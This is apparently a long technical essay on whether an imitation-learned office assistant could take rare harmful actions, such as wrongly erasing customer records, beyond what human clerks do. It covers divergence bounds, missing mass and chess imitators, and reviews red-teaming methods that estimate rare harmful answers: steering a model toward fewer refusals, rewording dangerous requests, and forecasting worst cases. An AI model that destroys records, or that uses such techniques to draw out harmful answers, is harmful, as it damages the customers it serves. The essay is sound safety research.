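At most 5.5 percent of states in any task were clearly stable, meaning that the deviation at least halved. It at least doubled in 3 to 31 percent of states, and the rest were in between or too uncertain to classify. The median growth rate was 0.6 to 2.6 percent per step, well below the 10 percent of the one-dimensional example. But in eight of the tasks, the deviation grew by at least 10 to 20 percent per step in the 5 percent of states where it grew fastest.

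When measured over only 8 steps, 40 to 85 percent of states were unstable. But deviations typically grew quickly for a few steps and then levelled off, so extrapolating the early growth to a whole task would greatly overstate the error from a single disturbance. Goyal did not test how the many small errors in a real run add up.

Letting the policy replan after each step often stopped deviations from growing but rarely shrank them. With replanning, only 3 to 88 of the states tested in each task were clearly stable, while hundreds were not. Goyal links this to training on demonstrations that included no deliberate disturbances.

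## How much can an accuracy guarantee say about rare actions?

The bounds so far limit how much an imitator's sessions differ from the clerks' overall, or how much worse they turn out on average. The safety argument concerns one particular event, wrongly erasing a customer's records. Clerks do this in one session in a billion, and the question is how often an assistant of known accuracy could do it.

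### From a distance to the probability of one event

Let B be the set of sessions with a wrongful erasure, p the probability that a clerk's session is in B, and q the probability that the assistant's is. Sorting sessions into B and the rest discards information, so it cannot make the clerk's and the assistant's distributions easier to tell apart. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove this for a family of measures that covers KL divergence, Hellinger distance and the largest ratio between two probabilities. For total variation, it follows from the definition. Any limit on the distance between the full distributions of sessions therefore also limits the distance between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), and algebra then gives the largest possible q.

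An assistant can reach this largest value by copying the clerks exactly, except that it makes sessions in B more frequent and all other sessions slightly less frequent, by the same proportion. The increase in B then uses the whole permitted distance.

Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so a total variation of e allows q = p + e. For a squared Hellinger distance of h, the condition is

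(√q − √p)² + (√(1 − q) − √(1 − p))² ≤ h

Dropping the second square leaves √q ≤ √p + √h, and so q ≤ (√p + √h)².

For a forward KL divergence (demonstrator to imitator) of e, the condition is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ e

If the clerks never erase records, p is zero and the condition becomes −ln(1 − q) ≤ e. So q can be as large as 1 − exp(−e), which is almost e. Raising p to one in a billion barely changes this limit.

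Reverse KL (imitator to demonstrator) swaps p and q in that formula. Rearranging gives an upper limit on q ln(1/p) of e plus the entropy of the pair (q, 1 − q). That entropy never exceeds ln 2, so q ≤ (e + ln 2)/ln(1/p). This bound is loose when e is small, and solving the original condition numerically gives a much lower one. If p is zero, any q above zero makes the divergence infinite, so q must also be zero if the reverse KL is finite.

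Finally, suppose that no set of sessions is more than c times as probable under the assistant as under the clerks. Then q is at most cp.

| Guarantee | Largest possible q | Clerks erase once in a billion sessions | Clerks never erase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation, e = 0.01 | p + e | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger, h = 0.002 | (√p + √h)² | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Forward KL, e = 0.01 | about 1 − exp(−e) | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
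| Reverse KL, e = 0.01 | below (e + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Ratio cap, c = 10 | cp | 0.00000001 | 0 |

At ten million sessions a day, total variation and forward KL allow about 100,000 wrongful erasures a day, the Hellinger guarantee 20,000 and reverse KL 8,000. The ratio cap allows one every ten days, while the clerks make one every hundred. The values of e, h and c are not equally hard to achieve, so the size of these gaps means little. It matters more whether q falls when p does. Under total variation, Hellinger distance and forward KL, q hardly falls, so the rarity of an action among people gives no protection beyond the copy's general accuracy.

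The Hellinger figure limits rare actions more tightly than the usual conversion suggests. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1 by the Hellinger distance, here √0.002, or 4.5 percent. That bound covers all events, including ones that happen half the time. For an event that the clerks almost never produce, the limit is close to the squared distance, 0.2 percent, even if the clerks vary in everything else they do.

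All of these guarantees apply to whole sessions. Forward KL adds up over the steps, but ratios multiply, so capping the ratio at 1.1 for each action still allows a ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, over a session of 100 actions.

### Which direction of KL training controls

Behaviour cloning minimizes forward KL, which averages over what the clerks do. That average leaves out an erasure that no clerk would make. If the imitation gives such an erasure a probability of 1 percent, forward KL rises only because everything else becomes 1 percent less likely.

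Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how much the two directions of KL divergence can differ. Suppose the clerks never erase records, but an imitator does so in 0.5 percent of sessions. The KL divergence from clerks to imitator is only 0.005, which suggests an excellent copy, but the divergence from imitator to clerks is infinite. If a reverse KL penalty is then used to keep a second system close to the imitator, a system identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, yet it is still infinitely far from the clerks. The penalty keeps the second system from doing what the imitator would never do, but that doesn't include erasing records, which the clerks would never do.

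Training on reverse KL requires probabilities that people cannot supply, and it would also help less than its reputation suggests. Reverse KL penalizes an excess only through its logarithm, so if the clerks were a billion times more careful (p = 10⁻¹⁸), the reverse KL entry in the table would fall only from 0.0008 to 0.0003. Guaranteeing at most one erasure in a million sessions when the clerks' rate is one in a billion would require a forward KL below about 0.000001 or a reverse KL below about 0.000006. Reverse KL has a real advantage only for actions that the demonstrator's policy rules out completely.

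Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, likewise conclude that KL divergence is of little use for rare events. They turn to Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and gives more weight to large probability ratios as α grows. In the most common notation, if the divergence of order α from imitator to demonstrator is D, their result becomes

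q ≤ (p × exp(D))^((α − 1)/α)

KL divergence is the limit at α = 1, where the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. At infinite order the exponent is 1, and *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) gives D as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any event, so bounding D is the same as capping that ratio. If D = ln 10 and p is one in a billion, the bound is one in 10,000 at order 2, about one in 16 million at order 10, and one in 100 million at infinite order. A guarantee of fairly high order would therefore be nearly as good as a cap, if anyone could obtain one by training. A Hellinger guarantee doesn't provide one, because chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to order 2, can be infinite when Hellinger distance is small, as Rohatgi and colleagues note.

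### What the running example guarantees

With a million sessions and log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000, log-loss training guarantees a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.002. Training minimizes forward KL, but the guarantee uses Hellinger distance because log-loss has no upper limit. If the clerks do something once in ten million sessions, the records probably don't contain it, so training probably won't penalize a model that gives it zero probability. That model's forward KL is infinite, but the omission adds only about 0.0000001 to its squared Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues give the same reason for preferring Hellinger distance.

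So the best available theorem for ordinary behaviour cloning permits a wrongful erasure in one of every 500 sessions. Since the clerks' own rate barely affects this bound, only more data can lower it. Lowering it to one in a million requires about two billion recorded sessions, even if clerks never erase records. Lowering it to two in a billion, twice the clerks' rate, requires about 12 trillion. Both figures assume the realizable case and exact minimization of the loss.

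### Why a better method would not fix this

A better proof or a cleverer training method could not guarantee much more from the same million sessions. Suppose clerks in one office never wrongly erase records, while clerks in another do so on average once in n sessions, where n is also the number of recorded sessions. With probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37, the second office's recordings contain no wrongful erasure. They then look just like recordings from the first office, so every training method must treat the two offices alike.

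This example alone doesn't show any danger, because an assistant that never erased anything would be safe in both offices. But a company can forbid an action only if it knows the action is wrong. Foster and colleagues' lower bound covers the case where it doesn't know, using rare customers for whom the clerks follow one of two rules. Suppose one session in a million comes from a customer whose company has been dissolved, and the clerks either always erase that customer's records or always keep them. In 37 percent of cases, a million recordings contain no such customer, and the assistant has to guess. If it erases with probability s, it breaks the rule in s sessions per million in an office that keeps the records, and in 1 − s sessions per million in an office that erases them. One of these numbers is at least a half, so for every method there is an office where, in these cases, the assistant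 does what the clerks never do in at least one session in two million.

That is far below 0.002, but it grows with the number of unrelated rules. Suppose there are 1,440 such rare types of customer, each with a frequency of one in a million and two possible rules. There are then 2¹⁴⁴⁰ candidate policies, so log |Π| is about 1,000, as in the running example. The recordings will miss about 530 of the types, and the assistant's guesses for those are wrong half of the time. Averaged over the possible rules, the assistant does something the clerks never do in 265 sessions per million, or about 0.00027. As long as the theorem has to cover cases like this one, a better proof or a better method could therefore lower the guarantee of 0.002 by a factor of about eight at most. The worst case of Rajaraman and colleagues also comes from such guesses.

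### Events that never appear in the records

A million sessions without a wrongful erasure also give only a loose upper bound on the clerks' own rate. If that rate were p, the chance of seeing no wrongful erasures in n sessions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. So with 95 percent confidence, the clerks' rate is below about three in a million. Their true rate in the running example is one in a billion, 3,000 times lower, but showing that it is no higher than that would take about three billion sessions without a wrongful erasure.

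Drug regulators apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule's origin is unknown, though the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound is often much weaker because there are fewer cases. If only 300 of the million sessions concern customers who have died, and none of them contains an erasure, the rule bounds the erasure rate in such sessions at 1 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that zero events mean little unless someone looked for them carefully. If nobody noticed a clerk's erasure, the training data includes it as an ordinary session.

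A good forecaster who had only a clean record to go on would not put the chance of an erasure at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, gives 1/(n + 2) after n sessions without an erasure, or about one in a million here. This is a reasonable prediction about clerks, but an imitator draws its actions from its predictions, so an assistant with this forecast erases records about once in a million sessions, a thousand times as often as the clerks. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an open-minded imitator in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little evidence to exclude them.

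The 3/n rule applies to a single event chosen in advance. The total probability of everything absent from a sample is called its *missing mass*. The standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. The reasoning is that if one session were removed from the records, the remaining sessions would include no other of its kind exactly when it was the only one. If 2,000 of the million sessions are one of a kind, about 0.2 percent of future sessions will be of a kind that the clerks' records don't contain. This estimates how often the assistant will have to act without a precedent, but doesn't predict what it will do.

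The estimate has an error of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million sessions, so it cannot confirm that the missing mass is as low as one in a million. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator, Good-Turing included, gets the missing mass right to within a small *percentage* for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses outcomes whose probabilities keep halving, with each probability then split between two values, a quarter to one and three quarters to the other. Which value gets the larger share is unknown. Two such distributions can produce identical samples while their missing masses differ by 40 percent. The theorem guarantees only that the estimate will be off by at least 0.01 percent with a probability of at least 0.01 percent, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve these constants,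 so the result matters mainly because it rules out a method that works for every distribution.

### When honest predictions produce errors

Missing mass also leads to a lower bound on a language model's errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. In their setting, all training texts are true and the model writes without a prompt. The model is *calibrated* if the statements it produces with any given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source of the training texts. Their simplest bound holds with probability 99 percent:

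rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose a calibrated assistant writes notes about past phone calls without looking anything up. It learned from a million true notes, a fifth of which appear only once, and plausible false notes outnumber true ones by a billion to one. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.0000003 − 0.007, so at least 19 percent of its notes are false, although no clerk wrote a false one. This does not contradict the log-loss theorem, because a model that could represent any set of true notes has a log |Π| far above 1,000.

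The bound depends on a *regularity* assumption, which in its simplest form says that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under this assumption, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that almost all of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. If the model spreads this probability widely, nearly everything it covers is false, and if it concentrates on a few statements, those few are probably false too. In their setting, the only model that never errs is one that only repeats its training data. They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new outputs closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. This is weak evidence about modern systems because such simple models produce a lot of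 nonsense, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for modern ones.

In practice, a model can look facts up or decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the missing-mass estimate to cases where the model can abstain. Kalai and Vempala say their argument gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Even if erasing a customer's records is rare, whether to do it usually depends on rules that a model can learn from other cases. The lower bound would apply where the right action depends on an arbitrary detail, such as which of two accounts with the same name belongs to the customer who asked.

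### What would justify a smaller estimate

The strongest objection to these calculations is that they describe worst cases. An assistant that reached the Hellinger limit would match the clerks perfectly in everything except wrongful erasures, and nothing in training pushes it towards that pattern. If it departs from the clerks in 0.2 percent of sessions, most of the departures will probably be errors like misfiling a form. The example with 1,440 types of customer is just as artificial, because it treats every rule as independent of the others. Real records may contain no wrongful erasures but 40,000 sessions in which a clerk checked a customer's identity before acting on a deletion request. A model that has learned this habit will apply it to customers who are not in the records, and its true rate of wrongful erasures could then be far below 0.002.

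I think this reply is right about typical behaviour, but it needs an assumption that the accuracy theorems do not contain.

The assumption is that rare actions are tied to common ones. Specifically, any policy that training could select and that fits the records about as well as the clerks' own policy does must give B a probability of at most cp, for some moderate c. This is the same ratio cap, but it comes from the structure of the model and the task rather than the amount of data.

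Mossel and Ohannessian describe two kinds of structure that make rare events learnable. The first is a smooth family of distributions with few parameters, where the common outcomes determine the parameters and the parameters determine the tail. The second is a heavy tail that roughly follows a power law. Even a very large sample then keeps turning up items seen only once, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate in percentage terms. A low log-loss guarantees neither condition, and a network with billions of parameters does not meet the first.

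For example, suppose a wrongful erasure takes three slips in the same session: the clerk opens the wrong file, overlooks the name on the confirmation screen and dismisses a warning. If each slip happens in one session in 1,000, independently of the others, all three coincide in one session in a billion. A million recordings contain about 1,000 slips of each kind, enough to estimate each rate to within about 3 percent. Multiplying the three estimates gives the rate of wrongful erasures to within about 6 percent, even though the recordings contain none. An assistant that learned the three rates and kept the slips independent would wrongly erase records at almost the same rate as the clerks.

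This all depends on the slips being independent. Suppose that in one session in a million, an oddly worded letter makes the assistant fail all three checks together. Its rate for each separate slip would still look right, but it would erase records a thousand times as often as the clerks. The experiments on self-conditioning give some reason to worry about this in language models, since they found that one error makes the next more likely. A million test sessions without an erasure would not rule out this failure rate, because the 3/n rule would only put the upper limit at three in a million.

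## How well do trained imitators match people, and how are their rare actions measured?

Theorems limit what an accurate copy could do, but they don't show what trained copies do. For common actions, online chess offers some of the best evidence. The website Lichess publishes its games with every move, the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks, and a chess engine can measure how bad each move was. Researchers can therefore compare an imitator's mistakes, as well as its usual moves, with people's. For actions as rare as a wrongful erasure, researchers have to estimate the imitator's rate indirectly.

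### Matching the usual move

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts the move a person would play, whereas most chess programs look for the best move (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). Because players of different strength choose different moves, the team trained nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1999, on 12 million games each (Maia Chess, *maia v1*).

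*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a successor to Maia that takes the players' ratings and the last few positions as inputs. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of human moves on a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia and 52.0 percent for Maia-2.

Even a perfect copy would score well below 100 percent because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position. Nobody knows what a perfect copy would score, so the 57.1 percent figure doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The score also depends on the players' skill. *Matilda* (2026) found that, in slower games, Maia-3 matched 52 percent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61 percent by players rated 2500 to 2800.

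A bigger problem is that this score ignores the spread of human choices. Suppose that in some position 60 percent of players choose one move, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third. A perfect copy that names its most probable move is right 60 percent of the time. A copy that gives the first move a probability of 98 percent and has learned almost nothing about the other two gets the same score. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that adding search to an imitator of individual players lowered its accuracy but brought its distribution of moves closer to the player's.

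Less common moves make up a fair share of human play. Tarun Kumar S (2026) reports in *Otter* that the move a person played was among the model's five most probable moves 91 percent of the time, so about one human move in eleven ranked sixth or lower.

### Matching the mistakes

An imitator that always plays its most probable move will make too few blunders, because any particular blunder is rarely the most common choice. To compare mistakes, researchers have to sample moves at random according to the imitator's probabilities. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, sampled moves this way from two networks with the same architecture and training data. One network received the players' remaining time as input, and the other didn't. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.2 and 55.5 percent. The gap was larger between their blunder rates in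 positions where the human player had less than 5 percent of the starting time left.

| | Blunder rate |
| --- | --- |
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Network that sees the clock | 11.4% |
| Same network, given a comfortable clock reading | 9.0% |
| Network that never sees the clock | 9.5% |

Under time pressure, the network without clock information made about 18 percent fewer blunders than people did, but it played worse than people when there was plenty of time. It had learned an average of calm and hurried play. This is a mild version of the problem with the unrecorded phone call, where the demonstrator acts on information the model doesn't have. The missing information lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the usual score.

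The clock-aware result is the closest match between human and imitated mistakes in this line of work, but each network was trained only once. People make these mistakes about once in nine moves, so the result provides little evidence about events a million times rarer.

The way developers select their data can also hide mistakes. The Maia-3 team discarded every position after the first time a player had less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier. That removes the part of the game where people play worst. On recent games, a larger clock-aware model by Dziwniel and Lu had a match rate with human moves 1.3 points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.9 points higher when players had almost no time left. Shuffling the clock information between positions removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. Similarly, if a company deleted its clerks' most chaotic sessions from its records, its assistant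 would be trained without examples of how clerks behave in them.

Chess also has actions that never appear in the records, because the website doesn't accept illegal moves. Allie, an imitator that reads games as a sequence of moves, gives illegal moves a total probability of about 0.2 percent, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). If this applied independently at every turn and nothing filtered the moves, about 8 percent of games in which Allie made 40 moves would contain an illegal one. Illegal moves are easy to filter out. Otter, for example, sets their probability to zero before it chooses. But such a filter needs a complete list of what is forbidden, which doesn't exist for office work.

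### How models distort rare sentences

Nobody knows the true probability that an English speaker will write a given sentence, so researchers can't check a language model's probabilities for rare sentences directly. To avoid this problem, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned. They then trained new networks on a million sentences from this artificial language and compared the new networks' probabilities with the original's on 500,000 further sentences.

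The imitators gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. They gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences, which the researchers made by corrupting real ones, rather than to common sentences. After about five passes through the data, one imitator gave its training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities but still gave new sentences too little. More training data reduced the error without removing it.

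Part of this result is mathematically necessary. The average of the logarithm of (model's probability / true probability) over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the forward KL divergence, so it is never positive. Every imperfect copy therefore underestimates, on average, the probability of the sentences its demonstrator produces. Rare sentences also tend to be longer, so small errors add up over more tokens. The finding about ill-formed sentences is more informative because it shows where the missing probability went. Since the imitators had the same kind of architecture as the demonstrator, the cause was probably limited data or imperfect training rather than an inability to represent the language.

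These networks were small by current standards, and the size of the effect may be quite different in larger ones. If the direction is the same, larger networks will take unusual but sensible actions less often than people do, and will more often take actions that no sensible person would.

### Why developers cut off the tail

A small probability of nonsense at each token adds up over a long answer. By LeCun's formula, if a model gives 1 percent of its probability at each token to continuations no person would write, about 63 percent of its 100-token answers contain at least one.

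Developers therefore rarely sample from the model's unmodified probabilities. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent, then scales those probabilities up to total 100 percent. Lowering the *temperature* exaggerates the differences between probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was 100 times as probable as another becomes 10,000 times as probable. At zero, the model always outputs the most probable token.

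These truncation methods remove sensible rare choices as well as nonsense. If people choose a token outside the 95 percent set one time in twenty, independently each time, the truncated model can produce only about 0.6 percent of their 100-token answers (0.95¹⁰⁰). The forward KL divergence from people to the truncated model is then infinite, even though the model's answers may be better.

Truncation also does not reliably prevent a bad event, because it applies to one token at a time. Suppose an assistant wrongly erases records in one session in a million. If the probability of erasure is one in a million in every session, truncation removes the danger. But if the erasures come from the one session in 900,000 that begins with an oddly worded letter, where their probability is 90 percent, truncation leaves the danger in place and may slightly increase it.

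### Rare events at the scale of deployment

A company could run its assistant many times and count the erasures. Measuring a probability p with a standard error of 10 percent of p takes about 100/p runs, which is 100 billion runs if p is one in a billion.

Behaviours too rare to show up in testing can still occur in actual use. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion samples a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion happens once a day on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63 percent on any given day and 99.9 percent over a week. A test of a million runs would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

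### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare event's probability by making the event common and then correcting for having done so. For the office assistant it would work like this:

1. The company builds an altered assistant that erases records often.
2. It runs the altered assistant, say 500 times, and finds 250 wrongful erasures.
3. For each of these sessions, it computes how probable the session is under the original assistant and divides by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the ratio is always 0.0002.
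4. It adds up the ratios and divides by the total number of runs: 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001.

The original assistant therefore erases records about once in 10,000 sessions. Running it directly 500 times would most likely have shown no erasures.

The first step is the weak point. If nine tenths of the original's erasures come from misread letters, but the altered assistant's erasures all come from opening the wrong file, the estimate will be about a tenth of the true value, and the 500 runs won't reveal the error.

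Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first careful test of such methods on language models. They fed random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, to networks of one, two and four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as estimated from 4.3 billion direct runs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. For the rarest tokens, the estimate from the direct runs rests on about four occurrences.

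Their importance sampling methods altered the inputs, using the network's gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely. They compared these with methods that don't look for an example of the event. The best of these records the network's final internal values for each input, splits them into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is the share of these cases that would produce the target token. This resembles multiplying the rates of three separate slips to get the rate of wrongful erasures, and it fails in the same way if the parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

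Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it can only work if its search finds an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, which thoroughly scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

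Angell and colleagues studied whole answers rather than single tokens. They sampled 10,000 answers from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its most probable token, but over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

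One way to reduce the sampling was to build an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which made it less likely to refuse. This version was then adjusted to stay close to the original, and its answers were reweighted to estimate the original's probabilities. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

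The researchers checked the method against counts from 10,000 samples, which can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked these. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured rate can't show that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

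*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also applies rare-event methods to whole answers. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments concern the readability of simple stories from a small model, not safety failures.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to excessively long answers, which waste computing time. One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens in reply to a random prompt.

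They began with 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens. They made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still led to at least 492 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. In this set the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens, and in the next at least 2,243. In the last set, about 23 percent of the answers reached 6,000. The estimate is the product of these shares:

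0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would find less than one such answer on average. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct counting in four cases and found close agreement. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities those cases cover.

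Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test, working with the network's internal values instead of text. They found that importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no example. This was less visible in the original comparison because Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which a company would not have. The method that recombines internal values never estimated zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were severe underestimates.

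The best method therefore depends on which errors matter more. Someone deciding whether to release a system that could do irreversible harm may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may give a harmful answer to a request with some small probability even if it refuses every time in testing. Some requests are more dangerous than others, so the worst of a million is usually more dangerous than the worst of a thousand, and they aim to forecast by how much.

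For each tested request, the researchers measure the probability p of the harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will fall on a straight line. The researchers extend this line to make the forecast.

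Suppose a company tests its assistant on 1,000 letters and finds the first two values in this table. If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of letters multiplies ln p by two thirds.

| Rank of the letter | Chance that the assistant wrongly erases records |
| --- | --- |
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Worst in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
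| Worst in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| Worst in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because sampling many answers to each request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues' method could provide better measurements.

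This kind of forecast assumes that the worst requests follow the same pattern as the less bad ones. If the assistant fails on one oddly worded letter in a million for a reason unrelated to its other errors, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary letters will not show that failure.

The checks behind these methods cover quite different ground.

| Source | What varies | Range checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
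| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Random inputs to very small networks, one output token | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| Jones and colleagues | Requests to Claude models | Up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed request, open models | Down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts, long or repetitive answers | Four comparisons with direct counting |

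The only checks at probabilities near one in a billion are therefore on single tokens from tiny networks. For whole answers from useful models, direct confirmation reaches only probabilities several orders of magnitude higher. An office assistant's sessions are also longer and more varied than any of these tests.

### The choice of inputs, and the missing human rate

Each estimate also depends on the inputs the researchers chose. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. If users were equally likely to use the original request or any of its 25 rewordings, that rewording alone would bring the overall rate to about one in 17,000. We could then infer almost nothing about the risk in use from the very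 low estimate for the original wording.

Eshra and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. They generate their prompts from the vocabulary of a second model, and changing that model moved some estimates by a factor of more than 50. They describe their results as controlled measurements for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

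Even with realistic inputs, these methods measure only the imitator. Suppose an assistant wrongly erases records once in ten million sessions. The company can't tell whether that is worse than the clerks without knowing the clerks' rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that the clerks' rate is no higher would take about 30 million recorded sessions without a wrongful erasure, 30 times as many as the company has. Most of the shortcuts don't work on people. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each action under the original policy, which a network can compute but a clerk can't report. Splitting needs many fresh attempts from the same intermediate point, but a clerk would remember the previous ones.

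Extrapolation might work, since it only needs a graded measure of how close each session came to disaster, such as the number of safeguards the clerk overlooked. The company could then compare forecasts for the clerks and the assistant on the same kinds of session. But both forecasts would assume that disasters follow the pattern of near misses, which may be true of the clerks but not of the assistant.

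## Can an imitator be built that keeps unlikely events unlikely?

The lower bounds on rare actions assume that the assistant has to guess when its records don't show what clerks do, as with the files of a dissolved company. It doesn't have to guess if it can hand the decision to a clerk. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* around this option. A *query* is a step at which the imitator hands the choice back to the demonstrator.

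Their setting is also harsher than the usual one. Most guarantees for imitation rely on every session starting afresh. Here the imitator acts in one long run that never restarts, so losing a client is permanent. It starts from scratch and keeps learning from its queries throughout the run.

### How the cautious imitator chooses

The imitator has a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it does the following:

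1. It updates the weight of every model, multiplying the prior weight by the probability that the model gave to each action the demonstrator took at past queries, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The number α is small, and the imitator never keeps more than about 1/α models.
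3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it queries, and the demonstrator chooses.

Suppose there are two models of how a clerk handles a request. The clerk either answers it or forwards it, and the probability of answering is 0.9 under model A and 0.6 under model B.

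| | Answer | Forward | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator acting on its own | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total including queries, if A is right | 0.87 | 0.13 | |
| Total including queries, if B is right | 0.78 | 0.22 | |

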